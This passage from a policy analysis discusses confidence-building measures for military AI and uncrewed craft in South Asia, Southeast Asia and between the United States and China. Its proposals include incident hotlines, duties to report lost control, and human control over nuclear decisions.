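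Anil Chauhan, who headed India's armed forces at the time, has since explained the timing from India's side. He says India wanted to achieve its objectives first and had further waves of strikes planned (Hindustan Times, *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'*, 2026). He also says a key principle was for India to deliver the final strike (Hindustan Times, *‘Once the Pakistanis picked up the phone…’*, 2026). He believes Pakistan sought a ceasefire because it thought its own strikes had worked. If he is right, the hotline became useful once each side could believe it had come out ahead. It would be less useful if both governments insisted on striking last. With autonomous weapons, the generals would also need to be sure that their drones could receive the order to stop by 5 p.m.

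India and Pakistan's older rules for peacetime airspace broke down as soon as the fighting started, but their older promise not to attack nuclear installations appears to have held. Rumours spread that India had struck the Kirana Hills, a suspected Pakistani nuclear weapons site, but the Indian Air Force denied them. A weapons store might not have been on the lists of protected sites anyway, because NTI describes the listed sites as civilian. The promise was easier to keep than the airspace rules because neither side needed to hit a reactor to fight a short conventional war.

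### What the two governments want

Pakistan's main complaint is its military imbalance with India, which has larger conventional forces. Pakistan relies on a strong conventional response backed by nuclear weapons, a strategy its officials call "Quid Pro Quo Plus". Khalid Kidwai, an adviser to the body that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons, said in 2026 that Pakistan would not accept any strategic imbalance and might review how it deploys its weapons. He was responding to reports that India had put about 12 nuclear warheads on a submarine, according to Indian Defence News' *Pakistan Signals Nuclear Review As India's Missile And Submarine Capabilities Expand* (2026). Many analysts see the submarine as a way for India to survive a first strike and retaliate, which is compatible with its declared policy of not using nuclear weapons first, but Pakistani advisers see it as a step away from that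 policy.

AI adds to Pakistan's concern. South Asian Voices argues that AI could help India locate mobile missile launchers by combining data from many sources, and that Pakistan has particular reason to fear this because it is compact and borders India. The article contrasts the $12 million yearly budget of India's defence AI agency with the $1.67 million Pakistan allocated to three AI projects in 2018. These figures don't cover either country's full spending, but they help explain why Pakistan would gain more than India from capability limits.

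India also has to consider China, which Chauhan calls a broader long-term challenge, though Pakistan's use of proxy forces remains a major worry for him (Rana, 2026, *Pak pacts may fuel ‘overconfidence’*). A ceiling on India's autonomous aircraft, agreed with Pakistan alone, would also limit what India could send to its Himalayan border with China. Disclosing to Pakistan how India's systems work would risk informing China too, since the two countries cooperate closely. India has generally avoided voluntary texts, and Asia Times noted in 2024 that it had signed neither the call to action from the military AI summits nor the American political declaration. After the naval collision, India asked Pakistan to respect their existing agreements, which weakly suggests that amending old texts would be an easier request than a new AI treaty.

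Mazhar Jamil, a Pakistani nuclear adviser, offered in London to set up a "robust crisis management mechanism" as a first step towards political talks, and called for outside mediation. India has long rejected outside mediation over Kashmir, so the mechanism would have a better chance if Pakistan dropped that request. Jamil also complained that India gives no notice of its submarine missile tests. The 2005 agreement on notice of missile tests covers launches from land or sea, so either India is not keeping to it or the two governments disagree about whether it covers launches from under water. They should settle this before they add rules for software.

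### Proposals for a South Asian code

South Asian Voices has called for a code of conduct on military AI between India and Pakistan, with a channel for AI incidents and unofficial talks between experts. Other proposals would extend promises that the two countries, or other rivals, have already made.

The first would be a joint promise that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) recalls that the American and Chinese presidents endorsed this principle in November 2024. India and Pakistan both explained their votes when the United Nations took up AI in nuclear command in 2025. The promise would be easy to make and would not affect India's rivalry with China. But it would not have changed the 2022 or 2025 episodes, because no machine was about to decide on nuclear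 use in either. In 2022, if the unnamed sources are right, peace depended on an early assessment that something seemed wrong with the missile. A decision-support system that rated the missile as an attack could have overridden that assessment even with humans formally in control. The promise should therefore also require an officer to check the original sensor data before an AI warning reaches the leadership.

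A second idea is for both countries to promise not to target nuclear command in AI-assisted attacks, including cyberattacks. During the fighting of 2025, India struck the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the organisation that guards Pakistan's nuclear weapons. A strike that close to nuclear command risks inadvertent escalation. The 1988 agreement is the obvious model, but neither country will give its rival a list of command bunkers. A promise without a list is harder to check, though each military could still remove whole categories of target from the software that recommends them. The promise should cover all attacks on nuclear command, not only those assisted by AI, because Pakistan would not care what had selected the target.

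Notice of tests could follow the 2005 agreement closely, with three days' warning, a five-day window and a minimum distance from the border. The same distance allows less time to react to a faster weapon. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour takes 16 minutes to cover 40 kilometres, which is long enough for a telephone call, but at the speed of the 2022 missile it would take little more than a minute. Notice would reduce alarm over trials of armed drones, but it would not have helped in May 2025, when both countries deliberately sent drones across the border.

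A new channel for AI incidents would probably help little without a clear duty to use it. India had a hotline when one of its missiles crashed in Pakistan in 2022 but, by most accounts, did not use it, and nothing clearly obliged anyone to call. The two armies could agree that an officer who loses control of a missile or drone near the border must call the other side's headquarters within ten minutes, before any inquiry. The officer would report what it is, its last known course, whether it is armed and whether anyone ordered it to cross. In 2022 the missile would have crashed by the time of such a call, but the call could still have reached Pakistan before it prepared a missile of its own.

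The duty to call is mainly useful in peacetime, which is when the 2022 accident happened. In the middle of a war, Pakistan probably would not believe the caller. During the May fighting, a claim that one drone among several hundred had malfunctioned would have sounded like an excuse.

Expert dialogue could prepare the details, starting with existing workshops. Jamil spoke at the eleventh in a series on nuclear stability in South Asia, which British and Pakistani institutes hold in London with officials and outside experts. Such a group could draft the form for the ten-minute call and decide what flight data each side would hand over after an accident. South Asian Voices warns that the two countries may struggle to define an AI incident, and that neither wants to reveal what its systems can do. They can avoid much of that argument by leaving AI out of the definition. If the duty to report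 applies to any missile or uncrewed craft that crosses the border without orders, the owner has to report it before anyone knows whether the software was to blame.

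## Southeast Asia

Southeast Asia has a regional organisation, ASEAN, that could oversee military rules, but the region lacks specific rules like those between India and Pakistan, which have no such organisation. ASEAN has had 11 members since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. Its defence ministers meet every year, and in February 2025 they adopted a joint statement on military AI, but the statement contains no rules about what forces may do. ASEAN and China have spent more than two decades trying to write such rules for the South China Sea and have not finished.

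### The statement of 26 February 2025

The ministers adopted the statement in Penang, Malaysia. The published text (ASEAN, 2025) has 13 introductory paragraphs and four commitments. The introduction lists the risks of military AI as "an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence and lowering the threshold for conflict", along with benefits such as greater precision. The ministers also acknowledge there that ASEAN members' armed forces are already adopting AI.

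The first commitment is to promote the accountable and responsible use of AI, on the principle that accountability "can never be transferred to machines". The second is to help less advanced members catch up through training, joint research and technology transfers. The third is for members to build their knowledge of AI together in existing bodies, such as the ASEAN Cyber Defence Network. The fourth is to encourage expert groups that include outside powers to take up AI "where appropriate".

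None of this limits what members may build or deploy, or requires them to give notice before sending out an autonomous boat, admit inspectors or follow any procedure after an accident. Puscas judges a confidence-building measure by who has to carry it out and who can confirm that they did, and here no one in particular has either role. The ministers mention human control over the use of force only in the introduction, as something that safeguards should include, and tie it to each state's own obligations under international law. A government that believes the law already permits its autonomous weapons would therefore not have to change anything.

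Two of the four commitments would make members' forces better at using AI, which is hard to reconcile with the worry about an arms race. There is a case for them, because a navy can hardly negotiate rules for technology it doesn't understand. But ASEAN members sometimes fight each other. Cambodia and Thailand needed a ceasefire on their border later in 2025, and training both armies to fly drones safely also prepares them to fight with drones.

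The statement still has some uses. An officer who wants to discuss a neighbour's autonomous patrol boat can start from a risk that the neighbour's own minister has acknowledged. Officials in the cyber network and the expert groups can cite the ministers' wishes when putting military AI on their agendas. The line about machines could also make it harder for the owner of an autonomous boat that rammed a fishing vessel to blame the software. But the ministers did not say whether the operator, the commander or the state is accountable, and a later text would have to settle that before the line could help two governments in a dispute.

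### What the defence institutes proposed

Six months later, officers and researchers from the region's defence institutes met in Chonburi, Thailand, to discuss what the ministers should do next. Their network, known as NADI, gives the ministers unofficial advice. The *Chairman's Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025) lists participants from nine members but none from Cambodia, and does not explain the omission.

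Several participants wanted far more than the ministers had agreed to. A research centre of the Indonesian armed forces proposed a code with limits on use and rules on accountability, as well as a permanent working group to write technical standards. Indonesia's defence university asked for a binding code with "operational limits". Brunei's participant proposed a code of practice with common standards for managing incidents, which the Penang statement lacks. A Malaysian institute suggested common guidelines in the short term and binding policies later.

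The meeting's joint recommendations were weaker. The institutes advised the ministers to develop a "Code of Responsible Military AI" and a "Defence AI Code of Practice", both for ethical, transparent and accountable use, but dropped the wording on binding force, operational limits and incidents. The ministers could therefore accept the advice in full and still end up with a second statement of principles.

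Some proposals would not have reduced tension. Malaysia's National Defence University wanted the ASEAN Cyber Defence Network to coordinate AI security work, including "offensive operations". Using the existing network would have avoided the cost of a new body, but a network that plans attacks is a poor place for rivals to explain how their systems behave.

The Singaporean participant, Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman, made the more modest suggestion that militaries could first use AI together outside combat, then draw on those exercises to develop confidence-building measures. For example, two navies might use uncrewed boats to search for shipwreck survivors. Each navy's officers would see how the other's boats move around crewed ships and what they do when the radio link fails, which is much of what they would need to know in an encounter at a disputed reef. Neither navy would have to hand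 over its software. However, an exercise would not show how the same boats behave when armed.

### From Kuala Lumpur to Cebu

The defence ministers met again in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October 2025. In the declaration of the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM, 2025), they welcomed the AI statement as a way to "enhance collective defence capabilities in AI" but did not take up the institutes' idea of a code. They did adopt a roadmap for the cyber defence network, a procedure for military cooperation in pandemics and a plan for search-and-rescue exercises, so they can agree on detailed procedures when no member fears losing an advantage. In the *Joint Statement by the ASEAN Defence Ministers* (ADMM, 2025) from the same day, they promised only to make use of technology in general.

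A day later the ministers met their counterparts from eight outside powers: Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea and the United States. This wider forum, the ADMM-Plus, runs seven expert groups on subjects such as maritime security, cyber security and disaster relief. The Penang statement had encouraged these groups to work on AI. ADMM-Plus' *Joint Statement by the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting Plus* (2025) praises their work without mentioning AI, and describes members' contributions as flexible, voluntary and non-binding. CNA's *ASEAN reaffirms unity and defence cooperation amid regional tensions* reports, though, that AI came up in the discussions in Kuala Lumpur.

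The Philippines then became chair and named AI among the key areas for its year (The Star, *Philippines aims to push for practical defence cooperation for Asean members*, 2025). In July 2026, ASEAN's foreign ministers expressed concern about how autonomous weapons could affect global and regional stability, according to Gokce's *ASEAN meetings in Manila demonstrate consensus-building capacity amid geopolitical uncertainty* (2026).

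The defence ministers' meeting in Cebu on 28 October 2026 produced less on the subject than this build-up suggested. Báo Mới's *Hội nghị ADMM-20* (2026), a Vietnamese report, lists five new initiatives:

- exchanges between young defence leaders
- closer links between the ADMM-Plus and another regional forum
- a workshop on chemical, biological and radiological threats
- a guide to the ministers' own procedures
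- a conference on maritime security and emerging technologies

The Philippines will host the conference with India in 2027, according to Daily Tribune's *ASEAN defense talks yield new initiatives, security agreements* (2026). The ministers also adopted two declarations, one for the forum's 20th anniversary and one for the 50th anniversary of the region's treaty of friendship. Twenty months after Penang, neither newspaper reports a code or any other measure on military AI.

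For the following day's meeting with outside powers, China sent its defence attaché in Manila, the lowest-ranking representative it has ever sent to the forum, according to Chinese state media cited in Daily Tribune's *Gibo pushes rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus* (2026). An attaché can pass on a proposal but probably cannot negotiate one.

### The South China Sea and the 2002 declaration

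The South China Sea is the best regional test of whether ASEAN could turn principles on AI into rules. China claims most of it, and its claims overlap with those of Brunei, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam. In 1988 a clash over a reef killed dozens of Vietnamese military personnel. ASEAN and China signed the Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea on 4 November 2002 (Inquirer, *Asean resumes push for code of conduct*, 2026). They intended the declaration as a step towards a code with firmer rules.

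The declaration's central promise is self-restraint, but the parties never defined what that rules out, so each government can describe its own patrols as restrained and its neighbour's as provocative. Koh (2026), in *A weak South China Sea code of conduct*, warns that a new code with the same gap would be no better than the declaration and would invite breaches. The word "responsible" in the Penang statement has the same weakness.

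The declaration did not prevent confrontations. Chinese and Philippine ships have collided, and China still asserts the claims that an arbitration tribunal in The Hague ruled against in 2016. Free Malaysia Today's *Tough to cut South China Sea deal with Beijing by 2026* (2025) cites a monitoring group's finding that at least one Chinese coast guard vessel operated in Malaysian waters every day from 1 January to 27 September 2024. Nobody can know how many more clashes there would have been without the declaration, but it has kept officials talking, because the working group set up to implement it also negotiates the code. The group held its 57th meeting in August 2026, according to *The 57th Meeting of the ASEAN-China Joint Working Group* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

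### Two decades of negotiation

The Associated Press dates the start of negotiations on the code to 2005 (*China, Asean advance South China Sea pact talks*, Business Standard), while others count only the last 12 years. In 2018 the parties adopted a single draft, which Koh describes as essentially a collection of everyone's proposals, with overlaps and repetitions. Diplomats quoted in South China Morning Post's *Is Beijing warming to South China Sea code of conduct?* said the first two rounds of work on the draft had covered only its least controversial parts. In 2023 the parties agreed to speed up the talks and finish by 2026.

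The Philippines, as ASEAN chair, pushed hard to complete the South China Sea code of conduct by the 2026 deadline. Early that year, ASEAN's foreign ministers promised to "endeavour to conclude" the code within the year, as quoted in ANTARA's *ASEAN aims to complete South China Sea COC by 2026* (2026). Negotiators held at least ten major rounds of talks. In July the ministers still welcomed the talks' "sustained positive momentum", according to the chair's statement (ASEAN, 2026).

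ASEAN and China missed the deadline for their South China Sea code of conduct. On 15 November, the Philippine foreign secretary, Theresa Lazaro, announced provisional agreement on about 80% of the draft's paragraphs, up from the 77% she had given the day before, according to The Straits Times' *ASEAN, China reach provisional agreement on 80% of South China Sea code* (2026). Negotiators had settled one of four major issues, agreeing that the code would build on the 2002 declaration. In the latest official estimate, on 18 November, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, said he expected the talks to conclude in 2027 under Singapore's chairmanship. CNA's *ASEAN expects South China Sea Code of Conduct negotiations to conclude* also quotes Lazaro as saying that another five or six months would have been enough.

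The 80% figure probably overstates how close the code is to completion. It is a share of paragraphs, so one on environmental cooperation counts as much as one on blockades. Koh suspects that much of the past year's progress came from merging repeated items. The unsettled text includes nearly everything that would constrain a ship's captain.

### What the parties still dispute

A Chinese coast guard ship could collide with an uncrewed Philippine navy boat while blocking it from escorting a supply vessel to a disputed shoal. Whether the South China Sea code of conduct would help in such a case depends on issues that ASEAN and China are still negotiating.

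The code would first have to apply at that shoal. Vietnam apparently wants it to cover the Paracel Islands, which both China and Vietnam claim, but China refuses, according to ABP Live's *South China Sea* (2026). Drawing a boundary for the code looks like conceding that the waters inside it are in dispute. A framework leaked in 2017 tried to avoid this problem by declaring that the code would not settle territorial claims. An AI code could use the same disclaimer, and it could also apply its rules to types of craft instead of areas. For example, a rule that autonomous boats keep a set distance from crewed ships works in any waters without an agreed boundary.

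The collision would also have to count as an incident. ABP Live reports an unresolved dispute over whether the term includes water cannon and blockades of supply vessels or only military force. Under the narrower definition, a coast guard could ram an unarmed boat without triggering any procedure. For uncrewed craft, it would be better to define an incident by its physical result, such as contact, loss of control or seizure.

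Outside powers are a further difficulty. According to Koh, China understands self-restraint to mean no military exercises with countries from outside the region unless "parties concerned are notified beforehand and express no objection". ASEAN members would probably resist this, since it could give China a veto over their exercises with countries such as the United States, India and Japan. The problem could be worse for an AI code because several members depend on foreign suppliers, and a trial of an American-made boat with American technicians aboard the control ship might count as a joint exercise. The United States would not be a party to the code, but it is bound to defend the Philippines against an armed attack in the South China Sea, so the talks between Washington and Beijing matter even for a collision that involves no American vessel.

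The dispute over whether a code should be legally binding has attracted the most attention. Andreas Ufen of the German Institute of Global and Area Studies argues that China, as the stronger power, has no real interest in binding itself. Some ASEAN governments also hesitate, partly because they would have to ratify a binding text at home. Ufen thinks a non-binding code would be little more than a declaration of intent.

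Non-binding codes can still influence what states do. States gave notices and accepted visits for years under the Hague Code of Conduct and the Vienna Document, neither of which is binding. Making a code binding would not remove the strongest party's incentive to ignore it, as China's rejection of the 2016 South China Sea arbitration ruling shows. Precise duties and regular meetings probably matter more than whether the code is binding.

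Koh argues that a code without credible enforcement is ineffective. In the South China Sea, the hard part of enforcement is imposing consequences, since evidence is often available from crews who film a water cannon or a collision. The annual reviews under the 1972 US-Soviet agreement relied on each navy wanting something from the other, but a small claimant has less to offer China. It could still ask for the video and the craft's logs to be sent to all parties within a fixed time, so that a refusal would at least be public.

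### Links and guidelines that already exist

While the code remains unfinished, ASEAN has adopted smaller measures. *ASEAN defense chiefs push for SCS Code of Conduct* (Philippine Star, 2024) quotes a list from that year's ministerial declaration: the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (which the Pacific navies adopted in 2014), the Guidelines for Air Military Encounters, the Guidelines for Maritime Interaction, and the ASEAN Direct Communications Infrastructure. Their stated purpose is to reduce "the risk of accidents, misunderstandings and miscalculation in the air and at sea".

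ASEAN's Direct Communications Infrastructure links defence ministries by hotline. In November 2025 the ADMM-Plus countries, including China and the United States, committed to timely communication through channels such as this one. The air guidelines cover encounters between military aircraft, and the maritime guidelines cover encounters at sea. All of these measures govern behaviour or communication, and none limits the military equipment a country can own.

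It is hard to tell how well the measures work. The ministers commended them in 2024 and 2025 but published no figures on how often anyone had used the links or whether dangerous encounters had become rarer. ASEAN could test the links regularly and publish the response times, as the OSCE does for its cyber contacts.

Another weakness of the links between defence ministries is that many confrontations involve coast guards. If a coast guard ship collides with an uncrewed boat, a message sent over the links may reach the wrong people first. The links would also need duty officers at coast guard headquarters.

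### Adding uncrewed craft and AI surveillance

The existing measures could cover uncrewed craft without a new AI treaty. The table shows one way to do it, with illustrative duties.

| Existing measure | Possible addition | What a neighbour could check |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for Maritime Interaction | They apply to uncrewed vessels, which keep a set distance from crewed ships | Distance, by radar or video |
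| Guidelines for Air Military Encounters | Uncrewed aircraft do not approach crewed aircraft head-on, and turn away first | Flight path |
| Direct Communications Infrastructure | The owner reports within ten minutes that it has lost control of a craft near another state's forces | Whether the call came, and whether the craft's course matches it |
| All of them | The owner answers for damage whether or not anyone intended it | The damage, though not always the owner |

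The duty to report loss of control, like the ten-minute call suggested for India and Pakistan, would be the most useful addition. The parties should keep a shared list of these reports to discourage false ones, since repeated faults near the same outpost would look suspicious.

These additions would do little against deliberate pressure, such as a blockade of supply vessels. They would work better between members that do not want a confrontation, such as when their naval patrols cross paths at night.

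AI-assisted surveillance is a different case because surveillance systems pose no collision risk themselves. Christine Lisette Castillo of the National Defense College of the Philippines told the institutes' meeting that AI could help detect and even predict incidents at sea, and proposed this as a focus for cooperation. The Thai participant wanted AI surveillance and autonomous patrols against smuggling and trafficking. Smugglers could be a common enemy for Southeast Asian states, as criminals are for the OSCE's cyber contacts.

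Sharing data on ship movements could also calm disputes, because two governments with the same radar track cannot easily make false claims about where each other's boats were. But a system that can track smugglers can also track supply vessels heading to a disputed shoal, and the state with the best sensors would gain most from everyone else's data. Indonesia's defence university noted the tension between secrecy and sharing, and the danger that an attacker could manipulate a shared system.

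Sharing labels generated by software could also spread errors. Suppose a program labels 40 fishing boats as a Chinese militia fleet because they sail close together, and passes the label to three neighbours. Each might treat the other two's reports as independent confirmation, although all three rely on the same mistaken label. Members should therefore exchange the underlying radar tracks and images, mark any label that came from software, and have an officer check it before they send ships.

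A planned ASEAN maritime centre in the Philippines could host such an exchange. ASEAN leaders supported the centre in May 2026 to coordinate work across agencies, according to PortCalls' *ASEAN adopts maritime cooperation accord with call for SCS code* (2026). The location could make other claimants, and certainly China, wary of sending data there. Starting with data on weather, rescue and smuggling would raise fewer objections than starting with data on warships.

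### Decision by consensus

ASEAN adopts its texts by consensus, and every party must agree to each clause of the code of conduct with China. The Chinese foreign ministry still counted 10 ASEAN states in the August 2026 talks, although ASEAN had 11 by then.

Consensus has advantages for a subject like military AI. Members with very different armed forces and political systems accepted the Penang statement, and none of them can now dismiss it as imposed by richer states. Brigadier General Win Bo of Myanmar told the institutes' meeting that consensus and non-interference preserve unity and trust, but can also slow the adoption of strong AI policies. Huynh, Lin and Fong (2026), in *ASEAN's Convening Power Meets Its Delivery Test*, see a similar pattern in the foreign ministers' meetings of July 2026. ASEAN kept channels open between rival great powers, but they doubt that it can turn this into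 practical results.

Thomas Benjamin Daniel, a Malaysian analyst quoted by Free Malaysia Today, pointed out in December 2025 that one hesitant ASEAN member would be enough to miss the 2026 deadline for a South China Sea code of conduct. He expected a text that might be valuable but would probably be vague. Delay would do more harm to an AI code, because a rule that names today's software would be out of date long before it was signed, while a rule on how a destroyer should pass another ship could still make sense after 20 years. This is another reason for an AI code to cover distances, calls and responsibility rather than specific software.

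A smaller group of states could agree on a code first. In 2023 the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., said his government had approached Vietnam, Malaysia and others about a separate code for the South China Sea. Diplomats involved in the main talks called the idea self-defeating because it would leave out China. That objection is weaker for uncrewed craft, because three governments that promised to keep their boats away from each other's ships and to report malfunctions would reduce the risk among themselves whatever China did. The greater obstacle may be that the ASEAN claimants, in Daniel's view, distrust each other as much as they distrust China.

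Some ASEAN members can also act without the rest, once all have agreed to let them. The Kuala Lumpur declaration welcomed an observer team for the ceasefire between Cambodia and Thailand, staffed by members that choose to take part. ASEAN states have accepted neighbours as observers on a disputed border, which is closer to verification than anything in their texts on AI. They did so only after fighting, and in Cebu the Philippine defence minister, Gilberto Teodoro, still promised to respect both sides' sensitivities, according to SunStar's *Asean defense ministers in Cebu for security talks* (2026). If a drone came down on that border, the same team could photograph the wreckage and record its location before either army moved it. Cambodia and Thailand could add that task to the team's terms of reference without waiting for an ASEAN code on AI.

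## The United States and China in the western Pacific

Southeast Asian states can agree on how to operate their own uncrewed boats, but many of the craft they worry about belong to China or the United States. The United States has committed to defend Japan and South Korea as well as the Philippines. A code of conduct for the western Pacific would therefore achieve little unless both powers joined it or accepted matching rules of their own.

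A global treaty is unlikely to regulate military AI competition between the United States and China soon. Yang's *Machine warfare is coming* reports that Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, said this in a lecture at Tsinghua University in Beijing and called for pragmatic dialogue in the meantime.

A deal between the two powers would have drawbacks for everyone else in the region. Kühn and Williams warn that allies such as South Korea and Australia may suspect China of using arms control to split them from Washington. Vietnam would have no say in rules for waters it claims. Taiwan's forces face China's at close range, but Beijing would not accept Taiwan as a party to any agreement.

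### The Humanitarian Dialogue draft code

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss non-governmental organisation that arranges discreet talks between rivals, made the most direct attempt at a code. It spent two years consulting Chinese, American and other experts and produced a draft. The participants were academics and former officials with experience in the military, diplomacy, intelligence, weapons design and law, according to the centre's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*. Some had attended the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The organisers wanted to avoid the public positions that governments take there and see whether experts could find limits both sides might accept.

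The draft covers weapons and related military systems with "significant AI components". The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's summary gives the aims of the restrictions but not the individual rules. According to the centre's shorter notice, *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, the experts agree that considering such restrictions could make the systems safer and reduce the likelihood of accidental use, intentional use and escalation. This does not commit them to accepting any restriction.

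The word "significant" would cause trouble in practice because a neighbour watching two drones of the same model could not tell one that uses AI only to steady its camera from one that uses it to pick targets. The choice of participants is also a weakness for Asia. Besides the Chinese and Americans, the centre lists a delegation from Europe and Latin America, but none from Japan, the Philippines or Vietnam, whose ships would meet such craft.

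The draft has no official status. Former officials have no programme to lose, so they can accept a limit that serving officers would reject. The draft is useful as a source of ideas that people from both countries have already debated. The centre has kept up its contacts in Beijing, and in 2024 and 2025 it and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held four rounds of talks between Chinese and European experts (Tsinghua CISS, *Summary and Key Outcomes*, 2026).

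The organisers also hoped to agree on limits before AI-enabled systems became too common for limits to be practical. The systems may already be that common. In the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University writes that both countries have widely integrated AI into their weapons and support systems. Under a code that banned whole categories of system, both militaries would now have to remove equipment already in service. Rules on behaviour could apply to that equipment without changing it.

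### Behavioural arms control and what China wants from it

Kühn and Williams call their proposal for East Asia "behavioural arms control". States would make joint or unilateral declarations instead of negotiating a treaty. The model is the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives at the end of the Cold War, in which Washington and Moscow each announced cuts to their tactical nuclear weapons. The declarations would cover actions, nuclear or otherwise, that most militaries regard as destabilising. Other states in East Asia and the global South could join.

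A declaration suits the American political system because party divisions in Congress have made it much harder for presidents to conclude formal agreements. But a later president can drop a declaration as easily as an earlier one made it.

Their most relevant suggestion for military AI is that neither side should let AI make certain nuclear command decisions without human oversight. They would also discourage cyberattacks on nuclear command systems and attacks on early-warning satellites early in a crisis. Other measures include talks on military doctrine and advance missile launch notices, which China already exchanges with Russia. Launch notices are easy to check because the other side can see whether the missile flies as announced. A promise not to hack a command system is harder to check because the victim may never identify the intruder or may identify the wrong one.

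China has reasons to consider such an approach. It takes part in more than a dozen multilateral arms control arrangements but avoids bilateral agreements that limit particular weapons. Some scholars think it sees these agreements as an American tool for weakening its deterrent. Kühn and Williams suggest that declarations about behaviour would also let Beijing present itself to poorer countries as a responsible great power.

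The two governments disagree about which behaviour is dangerous. In a 2023 paper, Beijing stated that "crisis prevention should take precedence over crisis management", which Kühn and Williams interpret as a complaint about American naval operations near China. On this view, the best way to avoid a collision is for the American ship to stay away. Rules for passing safely, such as those in the 1972 and 2014 agreements, assume both ships have a right to be there.

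The same disagreement would affect rules for uncrewed craft. If a code required autonomous boats to stay ten kilometres from any Chinese-held reef, the United States would probably see it as support for China's claims. If it required them to stay 500 metres from Chinese ships when passing, China might object that accepting the rule meant approving American surveillance. A disclaimer about territorial claims, like the one in the South China Sea framework, would not make China more willing to accept American patrols.

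### Preventing a crisis and preparing for one

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks on AI and national security. The first round took place in Beijing that October and the second in Munich the following February (Fu and Allen, 2020, *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*). The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026.

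*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper by Sisson that came out of these talks, separates two tasks that proposals for AI often mix up. She uses "governance" for measures that make a crisis less likely and "preparedness" for measures that reduce the harm if one happens. She divides a crisis into four phases: a technical failure or a government's decision to use a system, then an action, an effect and a response. In the collision over the disputed reef, these might be a software fault, the wrong turn, the wreckage and the armed jets sent in response. If the jets also rely on AI, the response can produce a new failure and start the sequence again.

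Planning for accidents is a partial way around the dispute over patrols. The United States and China could agree on whom to call if an American drone crashes near a reef, even if they cannot agree on whether it should be there. Beijing might object that such arrangements make the patrols seem normal, but it would need information about a crash as much as Washington would.

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, responded to Sisson with a list of possible measures. They differ a good deal in how far the other side could check them:

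| Measure | Main purpose | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of peacetime exercises with AI-enabled forces, and a report on safety lessons | Prevention | Whether the visible exercise matches the notice |
| Exchange of testing principles and procedures, but not code | Prevention | That the documents arrive, not that anyone follows them |
| Human authorisation for any use of weapons in routine encounters | Prevention | Very little |
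| No use of AI to interfere with nuclear command | Prevention | Only an attack that it detects and can trace |
| Shared categories of failures, incidents and dangerous actions | Both | Whether reports use them |
| Standard communication when a system has unintended effects | Preparedness | Whether the message comes, and how soon |
| Protection of official channels against AI-generated voices and text | Preparedness | Whether joint tests of the safeguards succeed |

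Preparedness measures are easier to check than prevention measures because each side takes part in them, while prevention measures mostly depend on what happens inside the other side's headquarters. Kahl adds that proving compliance could require so much openness that each side would fear espionage.

His rule on human authorisation would still be valuable. It applies to named situations, such as an air intercept or one ship shadowing another, and covers any use of weapons, however small, so an officer could turn it into an order. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua warns that in many systems the human does little more than give formal approval, with no real chance to intervene. He wants human control to be demonstrably credible, and suggests joint crisis simulations, advance notice of deployments and reports after operations.

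Sun's own chapter in the 2026 collection is more cautious and recommends that the two governments deepen the principles they already share before starting substantive military talks. They could invite Britain, France and Russia to promise human control of nuclear weapons too, or extend the principle to other strategic systems. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, so the two governments would have to identify the risks at each step of deployment and decision-making. This would be slow, but it could make "human control" something a commander can apply.

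Even the vocabulary is a problem, so the two teams have compiled parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese, to help each understand what the other means. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gained nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. But the teams had not agreed on a common version when Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) appeared. That article notes that the Chinese side had begun to define "meaningful human control", a concept missing from the American terminology. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

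### The official record from 2024 to November 2026

The two governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The promise covers the decision to launch but not AI that supplies the warning or sorts the options beforehand. Qi argues that much of the risk lies there, because AI enters such systems at many points.

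According to CNAS (2026), China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Donald Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the two sides did not discuss it in depth and had held no follow-up talks by May 2026. Sun gives a more favourable account, in which both sides said afterwards that they would continue to advance cooperation on AI. Both accounts can be right, since a general statement of interest does not commit either side to further talks.

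In March 2026 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said all relevant weapon systems must remain under human control. He was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI (China Daily, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026), so the statement was at least partly a criticism of Washington. At their Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI.

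The September summit in Washington produced the first agreement on AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, pointed out that the fact sheet gave no starting date for the channel and that it remained unclear which incidents would justify using it and what information the two sides would share.

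China's foreign ministry added that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The memorandum could matter more than the AI channel for a collision at sea. But a drone ramming a ship could count as an AI incident, a military crisis or both, so an officer would need to know in advance which channel to use.

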